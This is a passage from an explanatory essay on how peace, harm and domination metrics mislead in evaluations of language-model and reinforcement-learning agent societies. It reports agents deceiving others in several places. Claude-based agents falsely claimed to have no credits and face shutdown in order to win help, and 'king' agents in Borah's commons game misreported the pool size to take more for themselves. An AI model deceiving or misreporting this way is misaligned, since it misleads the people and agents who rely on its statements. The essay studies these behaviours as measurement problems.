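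However, the Claude world had the most verified deception. In 18 cases, an agent told others it had no credits and would shut down without help, while the ledger showed it had credits to spend. The researchers excluded 11 further cases in which agents spread false claims as part of declared experiments.

Deception counts need the same correction for exposure, which makes Claude's result look less bad than the raw count does. Claude's 18 deceptions in 150 agent-days come to 0.12 per agent-day, compared with at least 0.10 for Grok (four in at most 40 agent-days) and at least 0.10 for the mixed world (twelve deceptions). The GPT-5-mini world had no verified deceptions, but its agents did very little of anything. The Gemini world's rate was also clearly lower than Claude's, at 0.03, though its classifier came from the same model family as the agents and may have missed cases. The counts can also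 overstate the number of separate incidents, because a lie sent to five neighbours counts five times. All 29 flags in the Claude world, including the experiments, come from about six episodes.

Those flags all date from 7 April, the tenth date in the log, or later, so a one-week test would have found no deception among Claude's agents. It is hard to say whether the Grok and GPT-5-mini populations would have become more deceptive in a second week, because neither lasted that long.

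The other concern is that Claude's agents voted in favour 98% of the time, over 332 votes on 58 proposals. On the company's website, Akkil and colleagues call this a rubber-stamp dynamic. The voting rule probably exaggerates it. A proposal passes automatically once seven of the ten agents support it, and the proposer counts as one, so six quick votes in favour can pass it before three slower opponents vote. The Claude world averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, which is consistent with most proposals passing this way. But the Gemini world had the same rule and only 73% approval, so the rule alone does not explain the difference between the two worlds.

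Such agreement does not necessarily indicate submission. Nothing in the results suggests that any Claude agent had power over the rest, and people who share a character may simply agree. But the definition of peace used here also requires that agents be able to refuse one another. Because the ten agents almost never refused, the results provide little evidence about what would happen to one who did. The Claude world fully meets the condition of presence, but refusal and recovery went largely untested.

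### Equality among survivors

Survivorship bias also distorts the Gini coefficients, because M8 covers only agents alive at the end. The mixed world's 0.59 covers only the three surviving agents. With the usual formula, the highest possible value is 0.67 for three agents and 0.90 for ten, so the mixed world was much closer to its maximum than the other two were to theirs.

Counting the seven dead agents as holding nothing gives

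1 − (3/10) × (1 − 0.59) = 0.88.

If the Gini coefficient is calculated only over survivors, a lone survivor who owns everything gives a coefficient of 0, which means perfect equality. Whether dead agents should count is debatable, since they no longer need credits. Akkil and colleagues disclose that they count only survivors and warn that a change in one agent's wealth can shift the coefficient noticeably.

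They also acknowledge limits to the study as a whole. The results come from one representative run per world. They ran each configuration several times and found the general pattern consistent, but the numbers varied, so small differences such as 0.48 against 0.51 mean little. Because 15 days of continuous running is expensive, they used the cheaper models each company offered at the time, and all four companies have since released stronger ones. The study is safest to use as a demonstration of how deaths affect a crime count, since for that purpose it matters little which model ran which town.

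### How medical statistics counts events that death can stop

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because many trials count events, such as hospital admissions for heart failure, that can recur until the patient dies.

In a hypothetical trial, each group has 100 patients, of whom 80 are mildly ill and average half an admission a year, and 20 are very ill and average three. Without treatment, a group has 40 + 60 = 100 admissions in a year. If a drug kills the 20 very ill patients on the first day and has no other effect, the treated group has 40 admissions, so judged by admissions alone, the drug appears to achieve a 60% reduction.

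Dividing by time alive only partly corrects the count. The untreated group has 100 admissions in 100 patient-years, a rate of 1.0. The treated group has 40 in 80 patient-years, a rate of 0.5. The drug still appears to halve the rate although it has helped nobody, because it killed the patients with the most admissions. The same thing happens in the mixed world, where Flora and Mira correspond to the sickest patients. A rate per agent-day adjusts for the total time agents were alive, but not for which agents died.

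Statisticians call death a competing risk when it prevents the event they are counting. They respond by keeping two quantities apart. The cause-specific hazard is the rate of the event among those still alive and at risk. The cumulative incidence is the share of everyone who started that has experienced the event by a given date. For example, suppose agents face a constant 0.1 chance per day of a first robbery and a constant 0.1 chance per day of starving, both treated as continuous rates. The share robbed within 15 days is

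0.1/(0.1 + 0.1) × (1 − e^(−0.2 × 15)) ≈ 48%.

If starvation becomes three times as common, the share of agents robbed falls to 25%. The hazard of robbery is still 0.1, but half the agents who would have been robbed now starve first.

Dead agents can no longer be robbed, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to treat them as if they had left the study and could still be robbed elsewhere. That calculation gives 78% in both cases. The figure describes a world in which nobody starves, and it is correct even for that world only if starvation is unrelated to the risk of robbery. In this town the two are related, because thieves take the credits that agents need to pay for energy.

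For events that can happen many times, the corresponding formula is

expected events per starting agent = sum over days of (share still alive × events per living agent that day).

The Grok world had 18.3 crimes per starting agent and the Gemini world had 68.3. The daily crime rates per living agent were similar, so the difference comes from the share of agents still alive. Plotting the daily rate and the surviving share as separate curves would show which one had changed, and requires only a date of death for each agent.

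Some measurements, such as a patient's quality of life or an agent's final wealth, do not exist after death. Statisticians call this truncation by death and distinguish it from missing data, such as an uncollected questionnaire, where an answer exists and can be estimated. Comparing only the survivors of two groups does not solve the problem, because the treatment may have affected who survived, and the two sets of survivors may then be different kinds of people. A comparison of the Gini coefficients of the mixed world and the Claude world has the same defect.

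### Deciding in advance what a death means

In 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common standards for drug regulators, adopted a guideline called ICH E9(R1). Under this guideline, researchers define an estimand, a precise description of the quantity a trial is meant to estimate, before choosing a statistical method. The definition includes how they will handle intercurrent events, which occur after treatment begins and either change what a measurement means or prevent it from existing. Death is the most drastic of these events. The guideline describes five strategies for handling them, which apply fairly directly to agents.

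| Strategy | What it does in a drug trial | What it would mean for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Uses the outcome whatever happens in between | Keep measuring agents after a robbery or a lockout; impossible after death |
| Hypothetical | Estimates what would have happened without the event | Estimate or rerun the harm in a world where nobody can die |
| Composite variable | Makes the event part of the outcome | Count an agent as harmed if others attacked it or if it died |
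| While on treatment (for death, "while alive") | Uses the outcome only up to the event | Harmful acts per agent-day lived |
| Principal stratum | Looks only at people who would avoid the event under either treatment | Compare only agents that would survive in both worlds |

Reporting total crimes without mentioning deaths resembles the first strategy, and the guideline rules that out for terminal events because no outcome exists afterwards.

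The composite strategy requires evaluators to decide how bad a death is compared with a crime, which most would rather avoid. The Grok world had 500 fewer crimes and ten more deaths than the Gemini world, so adding weighted deaths to the crime totals would rank Grok as worse only if one death counted for more than 50 crimes. Many people would accept that weight, since most of the crimes were punches that killed nobody, but they should have to state it explicitly.

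The while-alive strategy is suited to measuring how agents treat one another from day to day. Its results need to be shown with the survival curve, because if the most quarrelsome agents are killed in the first hour, the harm rate will be very low from then on.

The principal stratum is the hardest to use in medicine because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Simulations come much closer to allowing this. Kade ran on the same Claude model with the same role in both the Claude world and the mixed world, and survived in both. It committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude world and three in 4,122 in the mixed world, all against Flora after she had burned down Kade's home twice. Deaths do not distort this comparison in the way they distort the town totals. However, we cannot tell from a single run of each world whether Kade would usually survive both,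 and three violations are very few. Repeating each world twenty times would show which agents reliably survive both.

In a simulation, an evaluator can also carry out the hypothetical strategy by switching off death and running the town again, which doctors cannot do with patients. But the result would need careful interpretation, because an agent that cannot starve has less reason to steal and might behave well for that reason alone.

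## Can recorded violence fall because the weaker agents have given in?

Even if no agent can die, recorded violence can fall almost to nothing because the weaker agents stop fighting back. The clearest example comes from the simulation in *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether language-model agents would follow the path that Thomas Hobbes described for people, from a war of all against all to obedience under one ruler. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since superseded, so the results are poor evidence about how current models behave. They are still useful for studying measurement, because the paper defines its measures precisely and reports them before and after the agents surrender.

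### A society in which surrender is permanent

Nine agents each start with two units of food and ten units of land, and each eats one unit of food per day. Once a day, each agent must choose to farm, offer a trade, donate food or land, or rob another agent of food or land. Farming yields food equal to the agent's land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. An agent may reject a trade it is offered, and no agent ever donated anything.

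The target of a robbery either resists or concedes. If it resists, the two agents fight. Strengths vary so little that an agent with a typical advantage wins only about 57% of its fights. If the target concedes, the robber takes what it wants and permanently becomes the target's superior. The subordinate may not refuse its superior's robberies or start any action against it, and in return the superior is supposed to protect it. If a superior later concedes to another agent, all its subordinates become that agent's subordinates too. Dai and colleagues call the society a commonwealth once every agent is subordinate to the same one. Because submission is permanent, the commonwealth is an absorbing state.

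All four baseline runs ended this way, and the one plotted in the paper got there in 21 days. Agents gave in because they remembered losing. Their instructions were to resist a robber until they had lost to it many times, so an agent that forgot its defeats had little reason to concede. Each agent normally remembered its last 30 events. When Dai and colleagues cut the memory, in the extreme case to a single day, the commonwealth took over 90 days on average to form.

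### What the fall in violence consists of

The table gives the rates across 85 runs, which include many variations on the baseline. Each rate is a share of all farming, trading and robbing. The rows marked with an asterisk follow from the published rates by subtraction or division.

| Measure | Before the commonwealth | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery attempts | 0.391 | 0.037 |
| "Violence" (resisted robberies) | 0.312 | 0.010 |
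| Unresisted robberies* | 0.079 | 0.027 |
| Share of robberies resisted* | 80% | 27% |
| Trade offers | 0.132 | 0.228 |
| Accepted trades | 0.044 | 0.068 |
| Share of trade offers accepted* | 33% | 30% |
| Farming | 0.477 | 0.737 |

Violence fell by 97%, but the paper counts a robbery as violent only if the target resists, no matter how much the robber takes. Under the commonwealth, nobody may resist the ruler, so the ruler's robberies cannot count as violence. In a group of nine agents, if the ruler robbed someone every day while the other eight farmed, the robbery rate would be 0.111 and the violence rate would be zero.

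The definition explains only part of the fall in violence. If targets had kept resisting 80% of robberies, violence after the commonwealth would have been about 0.030 instead of 0.010. The thirty-one-fold drop in violence therefore combines an elevenfold drop in robbery attempts with a threefold drop in resistance. The threefold figure is rough because the paper reports a spread of 0.011 around the final violence rate of 0.010. Unresisted robberies fell by only two thirds, to about one every four days in a society of nine.

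The drop in attempts is a real change in the agents' behavior, though the rules may have caused some of it. The ban on acting against the ruler can't have had much direct effect, because with eight agents under one ruler it rules out only 8 of the 72 ordered pairs of robber and target. The wording of the instructions may matter more. When an agent surrenders, it is told that it now knows everyone in its group well, that its superior protects its land, and that the superior will punish outsiders who rob it. Rulers are told that robbing their own subordinates brings them no fame. But none of the four available actions is punishment. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of living under a ruler from the effect of reading that life is now safer. Giving agents the new text without the new rules, and the new rules without the text, would help to separate them.

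Dai and colleagues count the rise in farming and trade as further evidence of peace, but one or both had to rise when robbery fell, because each agent has one action per day and the shares of farming, trade and robbery add up to one. Trade also isn't always a sign of cooperation, because subordinates must accept their superior's trades as well as its robberies. A ruler could offer one unit of food for five units of land, and the log would record a successful trade. The published acceptance rate does not separate these trades from voluntary ones, but it fell slightly overall, so it gives no sign that forced acceptance was common.

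Another result suggests that giving in can encourage more robbery. Robbers waited longer before their next robbery if their target had resisted. Dai and colleagues interpret this as learning from reward, because a robber whose target gives in gets the goods without risking a fight.

### Who ends up with the land

The distribution of land and food after surrender would show whether the subordinates shared in the benefits of peace. The software must already track this distribution, because every agent's instructions list what the others own. But Dai and colleagues publish no figures on holdings under the commonwealth, and the rates of farming and robbery cannot replace them.

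At the commonwealth's farming rate, an agent needs about 2.7 units of land to grow an average of one unit of food a day, which is what it eats. A ruler could therefore take 7.3 of each subordinate's original ten units, and so own about 68 of the world's 90, and the subordinates could still feed themselves in an average week. If the ruler took the rest as well, the farming rate might not change, because an agent without land can still choose to farm even though it will harvest nothing.

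### Threats that nobody has to carry out

In *Artificial Leviathan*, submission begins with a robbery, so it leaves at least one entry in the log. In other worlds, a target may give in before anyone attacks. Suppose a weaker agent has harvested ten units of food and a stronger neighbour demands five. The weaker agent hands over the five units or refuses, and then the stronger one attacks or leaves it alone. If the stronger agent attacks, it seizes half of the food the weaker agent still holds, uses three units of effort, and destroys two more units of the victim's food.

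| Weaker agent | Stronger agent | Weaker agent is left with | Stronger agent gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Leaves it alone | 10 | 0 |
| Refuses | Attacks | 3 | 2 |
| Pays 5 | Leaves it alone | 5 | 5 |
| Pays 5 | Attacks | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Solving such a game starts with the last move. If the weaker agent refuses, the stronger agent gains 2 by attacking and nothing by holding back, so it would attack. If the weaker agent hands over food, an attack would reduce the stronger agent's gain from 5 to 4.5, because too little food is left to justify a fight. The weaker agent can therefore expect to keep 5 if it complies and 3 if it refuses, so it complies. Game theorists call this a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each agent's plan is the best one for it at every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches. If the two agents repeat the game daily for a month, 150 units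 of food change hands without an attack. Two neighbours who leave each other alone would have the same attack count. If the software also logs the transfers as gifts, the pair with the extortionist will look more cooperative than the neighbours.

A smaller demand would lead to more recorded violence. If the stronger agent asked for only three units, the weaker one would still have seven after handing them over, and attacking it would still be profitable. Since handing over the three units would not prevent an attack, the weaker agent would refuse and be attacked every day. A demand of more than seven would also fail, because the weaker agent would do better to refuse and be attacked. The log records no violence only if the demand is large enough to make a further attack unprofitable and small enough that the weaker agent would rather meet it than be attacked.

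Attacks can also occur when the weaker agent misjudges its neighbour. If it thinks that refusing will lead to an attack with probability p, refusing is worth 10 − 7p on average, so it refuses whenever p is below about 71%. Among stronger agents that would attack if refused, the log then records attacks only by those whose targets underestimated them. As their reputations spread, attacks fall to zero and payments reach their maximum. *Artificial Leviathan* reports a similar pattern, in which agents with longer memories of past fights tended to reach the commonwealth sooner.

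Schelling gives the general argument in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of a book on military strategy. He distinguishes brute force, which means taking what one wants, from coercion, which means making someone hand it over. Unlike brute force, which works by being used, the power to hurt works best when held in reserve. He writes, "Successful threats are those that do not have to be carried out." Denmark suffered little damage in the Second World War compared with much of Europe, but the Danes had submitted because of the violence they could expect if they resisted. Similarly, a kidnapper who returns the victim unhurt for a ransom has still committed a violent crime.

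Schelling also points out that the right measure of success depends on how force is supposed to work. Having many prisoners is a sign of success if prisons are meant to keep criminals off the streets, but a sign of failure if they are meant to deter crime. A low attack count is similarly ambiguous, because it could mean that nobody is threatening anyone or that the threats are working.

Coercion often leaves evidence early on, because the victim has to learn what the other side can do. Schelling's example is the American capture of Mexico City in 1847, which took little brutality and won the United States everything it wanted from the war. The Mexican government had probably understood what was at stake earlier that year, when American guns bombarded Vera Cruz until it surrendered. An evaluator who discards the first rounds of a simulation as a warm-up may be discarding the violence that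 made the weaker agents give in.

### Fights that never enter the data

Political scientists met this problem when they tried to count how often threats deter attacks. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett judged that deterrent threats had succeeded in 34 of 58 international crises. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same cases and accepted only ten as real tests of deterrence, with at most two successes. Both pairs attributed the difference to how they had interpreted the historical evidence.

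Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, argued that the deeper problem was how cases get into the data. A crisis exists only because some state decided to challenge another. If the defender looks very likely to fight, opportunists don't challenge it, and the states that do are determined enough to accept a war. Threats against them are believable and usually fail. If the defender looks weak, opportunists do challenge it, and even a doubtful threat may make them back down. Across a set of crises, believable threats will therefore tend to fail more often than doubtful ones, even though making a threat more believable would help in any single case. The data also omit the greatest successes of deterrence, because no challenge took place.

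Fearon supports this with historical comparisons, which illustrate the argument but do not test it statistically. In 1914, Austria already expected Serbia to fight, so Serbia's mobilisation, though convincing, changed nothing. In the Venezuelan debt dispute of 1903, Germany had not expected the United States to resist. An American naval build-up then helped persuade Germany to negotiate, although it was not a very convincing sign that the United States would go to war.

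The same selection can reverse a ranking of agents. Suppose one agent is so feared that 98 of its 100 demands succeed immediately, and it attacks the two targets that refuse. A less feared agent also makes 100 demands, of which 60 succeed, and it attacks the 40 targets that refuse. The first agent ranks as more peaceful because it makes one-twentieth as many attacks, even though it collects far more tribute.

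*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) makes the corresponding argument about economic sanctions. A country that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to concede before they start. Most successful coercion should therefore happen through threats alone, and counting only imposed sanctions makes coercion look less effective than it is. Sanctions researchers have since collected data on threats as well. The equivalent in a simulation would be to log every demand, including those made in ordinary conversation, and what the target did next.

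### When giving in does not reduce harm

Submission lowers recorded harm only if the stronger agent was doing harm to get something that submission gives it. In *I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2024), pairs of language-model agents played a prison guard and a prisoner, and automatic classifiers scored each message for toxicity, harassment and violence. When the guard was instructed to be abusive, instructing the prisoner to be peaceful did not make the guard any less toxic.

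In Campedelli and colleagues' regression, a peaceful prisoner is even associated with a rise of about seven percentage points in the share of the guard's messages that were toxic, and they suggest that submissiveness may fuel abuse. This estimate is unreliable because prisoners with no assigned personality only met guards with no assigned personality, so the design cannot separate the effect of making the prisoner peaceful from the effect of giving the guard a personality. The finding that peacefulness failed to calm abusive guards does not depend on this estimate. It also fits Schelling's account, in which coercion requires that the victim's pain matter less to the coercer than what the victim can provide. These prisoners had nothing to provide, and the guards had been assigned an abusive personality.

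The same experiment contains a form of giving in that a count of refused requests would miss. Some prisoners had the goal of persuading the guard to let them escape, but many never tried, so the guard had nothing to refuse. The share who never tried was 90.9% for the model Llama3, 68.1% for Command-r and 47.9% for Orca2. Campedelli and colleagues think the prisoners implicitly recognised that they had little chance. The models may also have lost track of the goal, or avoided it because it involved breaking the law.

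### A king over the commons

In some worlds, domination makes the scores much worse. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) put four copies of the same language model in charge of a shared pool worth $120 for up to twelve rounds. Each agent can take up to $30 per round. Whatever is left doubles, up to the original $120, so the group can take $60 per round without shrinking a full pool. If less than $12 remains after a round, the pool collapses and the game ends. An agent's payoff in each round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves.

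Borah compared a group of equals with three unequal versions. A "boss" moves last, after seeing what the other three took, but has the same $30 limit. A "king" also moves last and may take everything that remains. In the harshest version, the king can also announce a false pool size before the others choose. The survival rate is the share of runs in which the pool lasts all twelve rounds.

| Version | Average fall in survival rate compared with equals, eleven models |
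|---|---|
| Boss with the same limit as the others | 34.5% |
| King without a limit | 72.7% |
| King who can also misreport the pool | 87.3% |

Among equals, ten of the eleven models sustained the pool in every run. The labels "king" and "peasant" do not seem to explain what happened under a king, since the results hardly changed when Borah replaced them with "Agent D" and "Agent A" for two of the models.

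No agent in these games can attack another, so a count of attacks would be zero in every version. The survival rate detects the damage because the king's greed destroys something the evaluator measures. Unlike the subordinates in *Artificial Leviathan*, many of the subordinates here do not give way. Agents running on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often reasoned that the king would take whatever they left, so they took the full $30 themselves. Expecting domination can therefore lead subordinates to help empty the pool before the king has taken anything.

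GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Flash were exceptions. When the king could not misreport the pool, it lasted all twelve rounds in every run. Gemini's king took an average of 15% of what the others had left, and exceeded an equal share of the sustainable amount in only one round. These groups had the same 100% survival rate as groups of equals, so an evaluator who looked only at survival could not have known there was a king. But once the king could misreport the pool, survival fell to 60% for GPT-4o and to zero for Gemini. Gemini's five runs under the king who could not misreport also show no variation in the reported scores, so they may amount to a single run repeated five times.

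Misreporting can do harm that a survival score doesn't measure. In Borah's statistical analysis of six of the models, giving an unlimited king the power to misreport did not detectably shorten the life of the pool. But the king's share of what the others left rose from about 56% to 65%, and payoffs became less equal. Most models announced less than the true amount, which encourages the others to take less and leaves more for the king.

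Domination therefore does not reliably produce a good score, and under most of Borah's kings the score was terrible. For a dominated world to look peaceful or well run, the dominant agent has to hold back enough to keep the world going, and the weaker agents have to give way instead of grabbing what they can. *Artificial Leviathan* ensured that the weaker agents gave way by making submission permanent.

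### Is order under one ruler bad?

Hobbes would have had few objections to the commonwealth in *Artificial Leviathan*. He argued that people without a common power live in constant fear of one another, and that almost any government is better than that. He also held that submitting to a conqueror out of fear creates a government as legitimate as one founded by agreement. On this view, it matters little that the violence stopped because the weak gave in. In a society of nine agents, resisted robberies fell from almost three per day to about one every eleven days, and the subordinates could farm. Conflict researchers make a similar argument about São Paulo, where one gang's monopoly may have reduced murders.

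In Hobbes's theory, subjects owe obedience only while the ruler can protect them, so applying it here requires evidence of protection. Dai and colleagues show that robbery became rare, but not that the ruler contributed to the decline. Their contract also binds subordinates to a ruler who does nothing for them, which is a stronger obligation than Hobbes required.

His argument also depends on what would happen without a ruler. In *Artificial Leviathan*, the alternative looks like war. When a setting confined agents to their most probable answers, they only robbed and resisted, and the commonwealth formed late or never. But the instructions called for much of that conflict. They told agents that no ethical considerations restrained them and that they had to rob when food ran out. Food was not especially scarce, since ten units of land yielded an average of five units of food per harvest and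 an agent ate one per day. Borah's equals, whose instructions encouraged neither greed nor cooperation, mostly managed their pool without a ruler, and adding a king usually caused a problem rather than solving one.

The economist Mancur Olson argued that self-interest can make a settled ruler less destructive than a series of raiders. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on. A stationary bandit, who expects to rob the same people next year, does better to take a regular share, leave them a reason to work, and keep other bandits away. Olson did not think this made the bandit good, and he preferred democracy.

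Borah's game shows how strong that incentive can be. Suppose the three peasants take $12 each, leaving $84. A king who takes it all earns 28 points and ends the game, while taking only $24 earns him 23 points and lets the pool refill completely. If he takes $24 for eleven rounds and everything in the twelfth, he earns 281 points, ten times what he would get by taking everything at once. GPT-4o's king behaved roughly like this in Borah's example. It took about $15 per round and then about $75 in the last one, when it wrote that "there is no need to consider sustainability". Olson's theory predicts this ending too, since a ruler without a future has no reason to hold back. Many of the other kings failed to serve even their own interest. GPT-4o-mini's king worked out its payoff for a single round, took $72 of the remaining $78, and destroyed its own income.

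To judge a ruler by Olson's standard, an evaluator needs to know how much the subjects produce and keep over a period long enough for short-sighted taking to cause damage. Borah reports payoffs, so readers can judge rulers this way. Dai and colleagues would have to add figures on land and food.

The philosopher Philip Pettit rejects this whole line of defence. Writing in the republican tradition behind the American colonists' complaint about the penny, he argues that a slave with a kindly master is still unfree, because even if the master never uses violence, the slave lives at his mercy and has to stay in his good graces. Pettit judges domination by what the powerful party could do unchecked, which an evaluator can partly establish by reading the rules before the simulation starts. Borah's king may take everything that remains, and nobody can stop him. By this standard, the peasants in one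 run of the GPT-4o game were as dominated in the first round, when the king took nothing, as in the last round. For agents with less clearly defined powers, testing whether a target can refuse without suffering for it would be a better test of domination in Pettit's sense than counting attacks.

Pettit's remedy is to limit power instead of hoping for a good master, and one of Borah's comparisons supports it. The boss has the same position as the king but cannot take more than $30. Across six models, the pool lasted an average of 8.2 rounds under a boss and 4.5 under a king. In 30 matched pairs of runs, it lasted longer under the boss 22 times and longer under the king once. The limit worked for models with very different inclinations, although most of them still did worse under a boss than as equals.

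Critics of Pettit, including the philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a ruler who will almost certainly never interfere takes away very little of it. If they are right, a long record of restraint is valuable evidence, and an evaluator could try to estimate the probability of interference from it. Borah's GPT-4o king shows how difficult this can be, because a forecast based on its first eleven rounds of restraint would have been badly wrong about the twelfth.

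## What do the peace scores of reinforcement learning benchmarks measure?

Borah's kings could empty a shared pool, but they could not attack the other players. In the commons game, a simulation widely used to test reinforcement learning agents, the agents also have a weapon, and one of the game's scores is called peace. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced the game and its scores. The paper's learning algorithm is long out of date, but researchers still use the game, now usually called Harvest or Commons Harvest, and still calculate the scores.

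### The commons game and its four scores

Twelve agents move around a grid and collect apples, which grow back only near other apples. If more than four apples remain within two squares of an empty spot, that spot has a 10% chance of regrowing its apple at each step. The chance is 1% with one or two apples left and zero with none, so a patch that the agents strip bare stays bare until the next episode. Economists call this problem the tragedy of the commons, because each agent does best by picking quickly, but if they all do so, the apples soon run out.

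Agents can also fire a beam that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. A hit does not directly change anyone's reward, but the victim can't collect apples while it is out, and the attacker loses a little time chasing and aiming.

Each agent learns only from its own reward. Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number could describe how the group was doing, so they defined four. For an episode of T steps with N agents, where Rᵢ is the total reward of agent i, the scores are

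efficiency = (sum of all Rᵢ) / T

equality = 1 − (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all i and j) / (2N × sum of all Rᵢ)

sustainability = average over agents of the mean time step at which each collects reward

peace = (N × T − total steps that agents spend removed) / T

Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient. Peace is the average number of agents in play, so its maximum here is 12. The table shows the peace score for some invented episodes of 1,000 steps.

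| What happens | Hits | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody fires | 0 | 12 |
| Each of the twelve agents takes ten hits | 120 | 9 |
| Three agents are hit again every time they return | 120 | 9 |
| One agent hits the other eleven once each, and they then keep away from its apples | 11 | 11.7 |
| One agent hits the other eleven at step 100, in a world where removal is permanent | 11 | 2.1 |

The score measures how many agents are missing, so a lone survivor cannot get a high one. In this respect it is better than a count of attacks. The last two episodes contain the same number of hits, but the score is very low in the one where the victims never return.

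However, the score is the same when all the agents fight each other as when three of them are persecuted. It is also close to its maximum when eleven agents are alive but too wary to approach the good apples. Of the three conditions for peace (presence, refusal and recovery), the score measures only presence.

The sustainability score is also undefined for some agents, because it uses the mean time at which an agent collects apples. That mean is about 500 for an agent that collects steadily throughout the episode, and about 250 for one that collects steadily until the apples run out at step 500. But an agent that never gets an apple has no mean collection time. Whoever calculates the score must leave that agent out or invent a number for it, and leaving it out introduces survivorship bias.

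### Peace falls while the harvest recovers

Perolat and colleagues describe three phases of training. In the first, which lasts about 900 episodes, the agents start by wandering at random and slowly learn to head for areas with more apples. Apples stay plentiful, and firing the beam brings no benefit, so the agents learn to stop firing and the peace score rises.

Then the agents become too good at harvesting. At the low point they collect less than half as many apples per episode as when they acted at random, and the map is bare about halfway through the episode. The peace score had been rising before this, so it did not predict the decline.

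From about episode 1,500, the agents learn that removing a rival when apples are scarce leaves more for them. Later they also remove rivals when apples are more plentiful. Peace falls steadily, while efficiency and sustainability climb back to slightly above their original levels. Perolat and colleagues explain that each hit leaves one fewer agent harvesting for 25 steps, which gives the apples time to regrow. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) attributes sustainability in this game to the exclusion of competitors rather than voluntary restraint.

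A second training run, with the beam disabled, supports this explanation. Those agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended, and their final sustainability was considerably lower. Their peace score was a perfect 12 because they could not remove one another. But besides reducing the number of harvesters, the beam takes up the attackers' time and may keep agents away from contested patches. Training a smaller group without a beam would isolate the effect of group size.

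Perolat and colleagues also estimated the returns agents would get if each had to choose between a trained policy that uses the beam and one that does not. Late in training, using the beam gave an agent a higher return whatever the others chose, so self-interested agents would all end up using it. The group's average return was highest when seven agents were peaceful and five used the beam. Once more than five agents were peaceful, converting another one raised the returns of the remaining beam users and lowered those of the other peaceful agents. If average returns rise as agents give up the beam, the gain may therefore be going to the agents that still use it.

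These results show that peace and welfare do not always rise and fall together. Peace was still falling in the last phase, and Perolat and colleagues report no recovery once agents had learned to exclude one another, so the results do not show violence dying down after a winner has taken control. The low peace score correctly indicated a problem, while the good scores for efficiency and sustainability were misleading.

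### Holding a territory

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. That agent learned to hold a territory, driving the others out and harvesting sustainably inside. It ranged over a smaller part of the map than the other eleven but collected more apples, because they generally depleted the much larger area left to them.

This is a fairly pure form of domination, since one agent could remove the others and none of them could respond. The peace score could still be high. If the armed agent hit one intruder every 25 steps, an average of 11 of the 12 agents would remain in play.

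Perolat and colleagues then gave every agent the beam and varied the walls. Some maps had regions with a single entrance, which one agent could guard. Another map had extra entrances to each region, and another had no interior walls. Outcomes were more unequal where it was easier to keep others out. On the single-entrance maps, the first agent to learn to do this could take most of the reward for a long time. Its lead eventually faded when the regions were equally rich, but on a map with one richer region the others never caught up. On the two more open maps, the first agent to learn gained no such advantage.

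The equality score can detect this kind of exclusion when the peace score does not. If four agents each held a region and collected the same amount while the other eight got nothing, equality would be 0.33. Peace could still be close to 12 if the eight had stopped trying to enter the regions.

Territories are not always a form of domination. An owner, like Olson's settled ruler, has a reason to leave some of the resource for later, and Perolat and colleagues point to real fisheries where people have solved the problem of overfishing by dividing up the water. Whether a territory is a form of domination depends on whether those outside it can make a living elsewhere. In the experiment with one armed agent, the other agents had most of the map but ruined it by overharvesting. They were therefore partly responsible for their own poverty, although the armed agent also kept them out of the one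 area that stayed healthy.

### Melting Pot's two populations

Perolat and colleagues studied agents that had trained together. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, introduced a benchmark that tests how agents perform alongside agents they have not trained with. The agents under test, called the focal population, can train in a game world for as long as their developers like. In the test, they share that world with unfamiliar bots from a background population. The focal agents are the majority in a resident scenario and the minority in a visitor scenario. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, expanded the benchmark to more than 50 worlds and 250 scenarios.

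The main score is the focal per-capita return, which is the average reward of the focal agents. The designers wanted one measure for the whole suite, and the total reward of all players would not work because it is always zero in purely competitive games. But because the score leaves out the bots' rewards, focal agents can score well by taking from the bots.

Commons Harvest: Closed is based on the walled maps of 2017. Its apples grow in rooms that a single agent can defend. In one visitor scenario, two focal agents start inside the rooms, and the bots outside never fire but harvest unsustainably. Agapiou and colleagues write that the focal agents need to keep these bots out, which is reasonable because the bots would strip the rooms. In two other scenarios, the bots fire, but they harvest sustainably if they gain control of a room. The focal agents still score best by holding the rooms or,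 if they lose one, by getting back in past the guard.

Suppose two focal agents in a visitor scenario hold the rooms and collect 100 apples each, while five bots get nothing. The focal score is 100. If all seven shared the rooms carefully and collected 40 each, the total harvest would rise from 200 to 280, but the focal score would fall to 40.

In a resident scenario with five focal agents, the score also ignores inequality among the agents under test. If two agents collect 100 apples each and three get none, the average is 40, the same as if all five take turns and collect 40 each. Agapiou and colleagues say that turn-taking could in principle do as well as exclusion with less inequality, but that they have never seen agents learn it spontaneously. They acknowledge that their score would not really reward turn-taking, because the score is "insensitive to the distribution of rewards over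 players".

A related world, Commons Harvest: Partnership, requires two agents to guard a room together. Each must trust the other to hold its entrance and to leave enough apples for them to grow back. The two agents do cooperate, but they do so to keep everyone else out. A high score is evidence that agents can work with a partner, but only weak evidence about how they treat anyone else.

Both Melting Pot papers recommend secondary scores that would help detect domination. One is the background per-capita return, the bots' average reward, which in the invented visitor scenario would be zero under exclusion and 40 under sharing. Leibo and colleagues also measure equality among the bots, which would show whether a few bots did very badly despite an acceptable average.

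When the researchers scored their own agents, the bots generally earned more alongside those trained to maximise the group's reward than alongside selfish ones. Equality among the bots usually did not fall. In a version of the game of chicken, the bots' returns rose greatly but became slightly less equal, probably because not every bot could find a generous partner to exploit.

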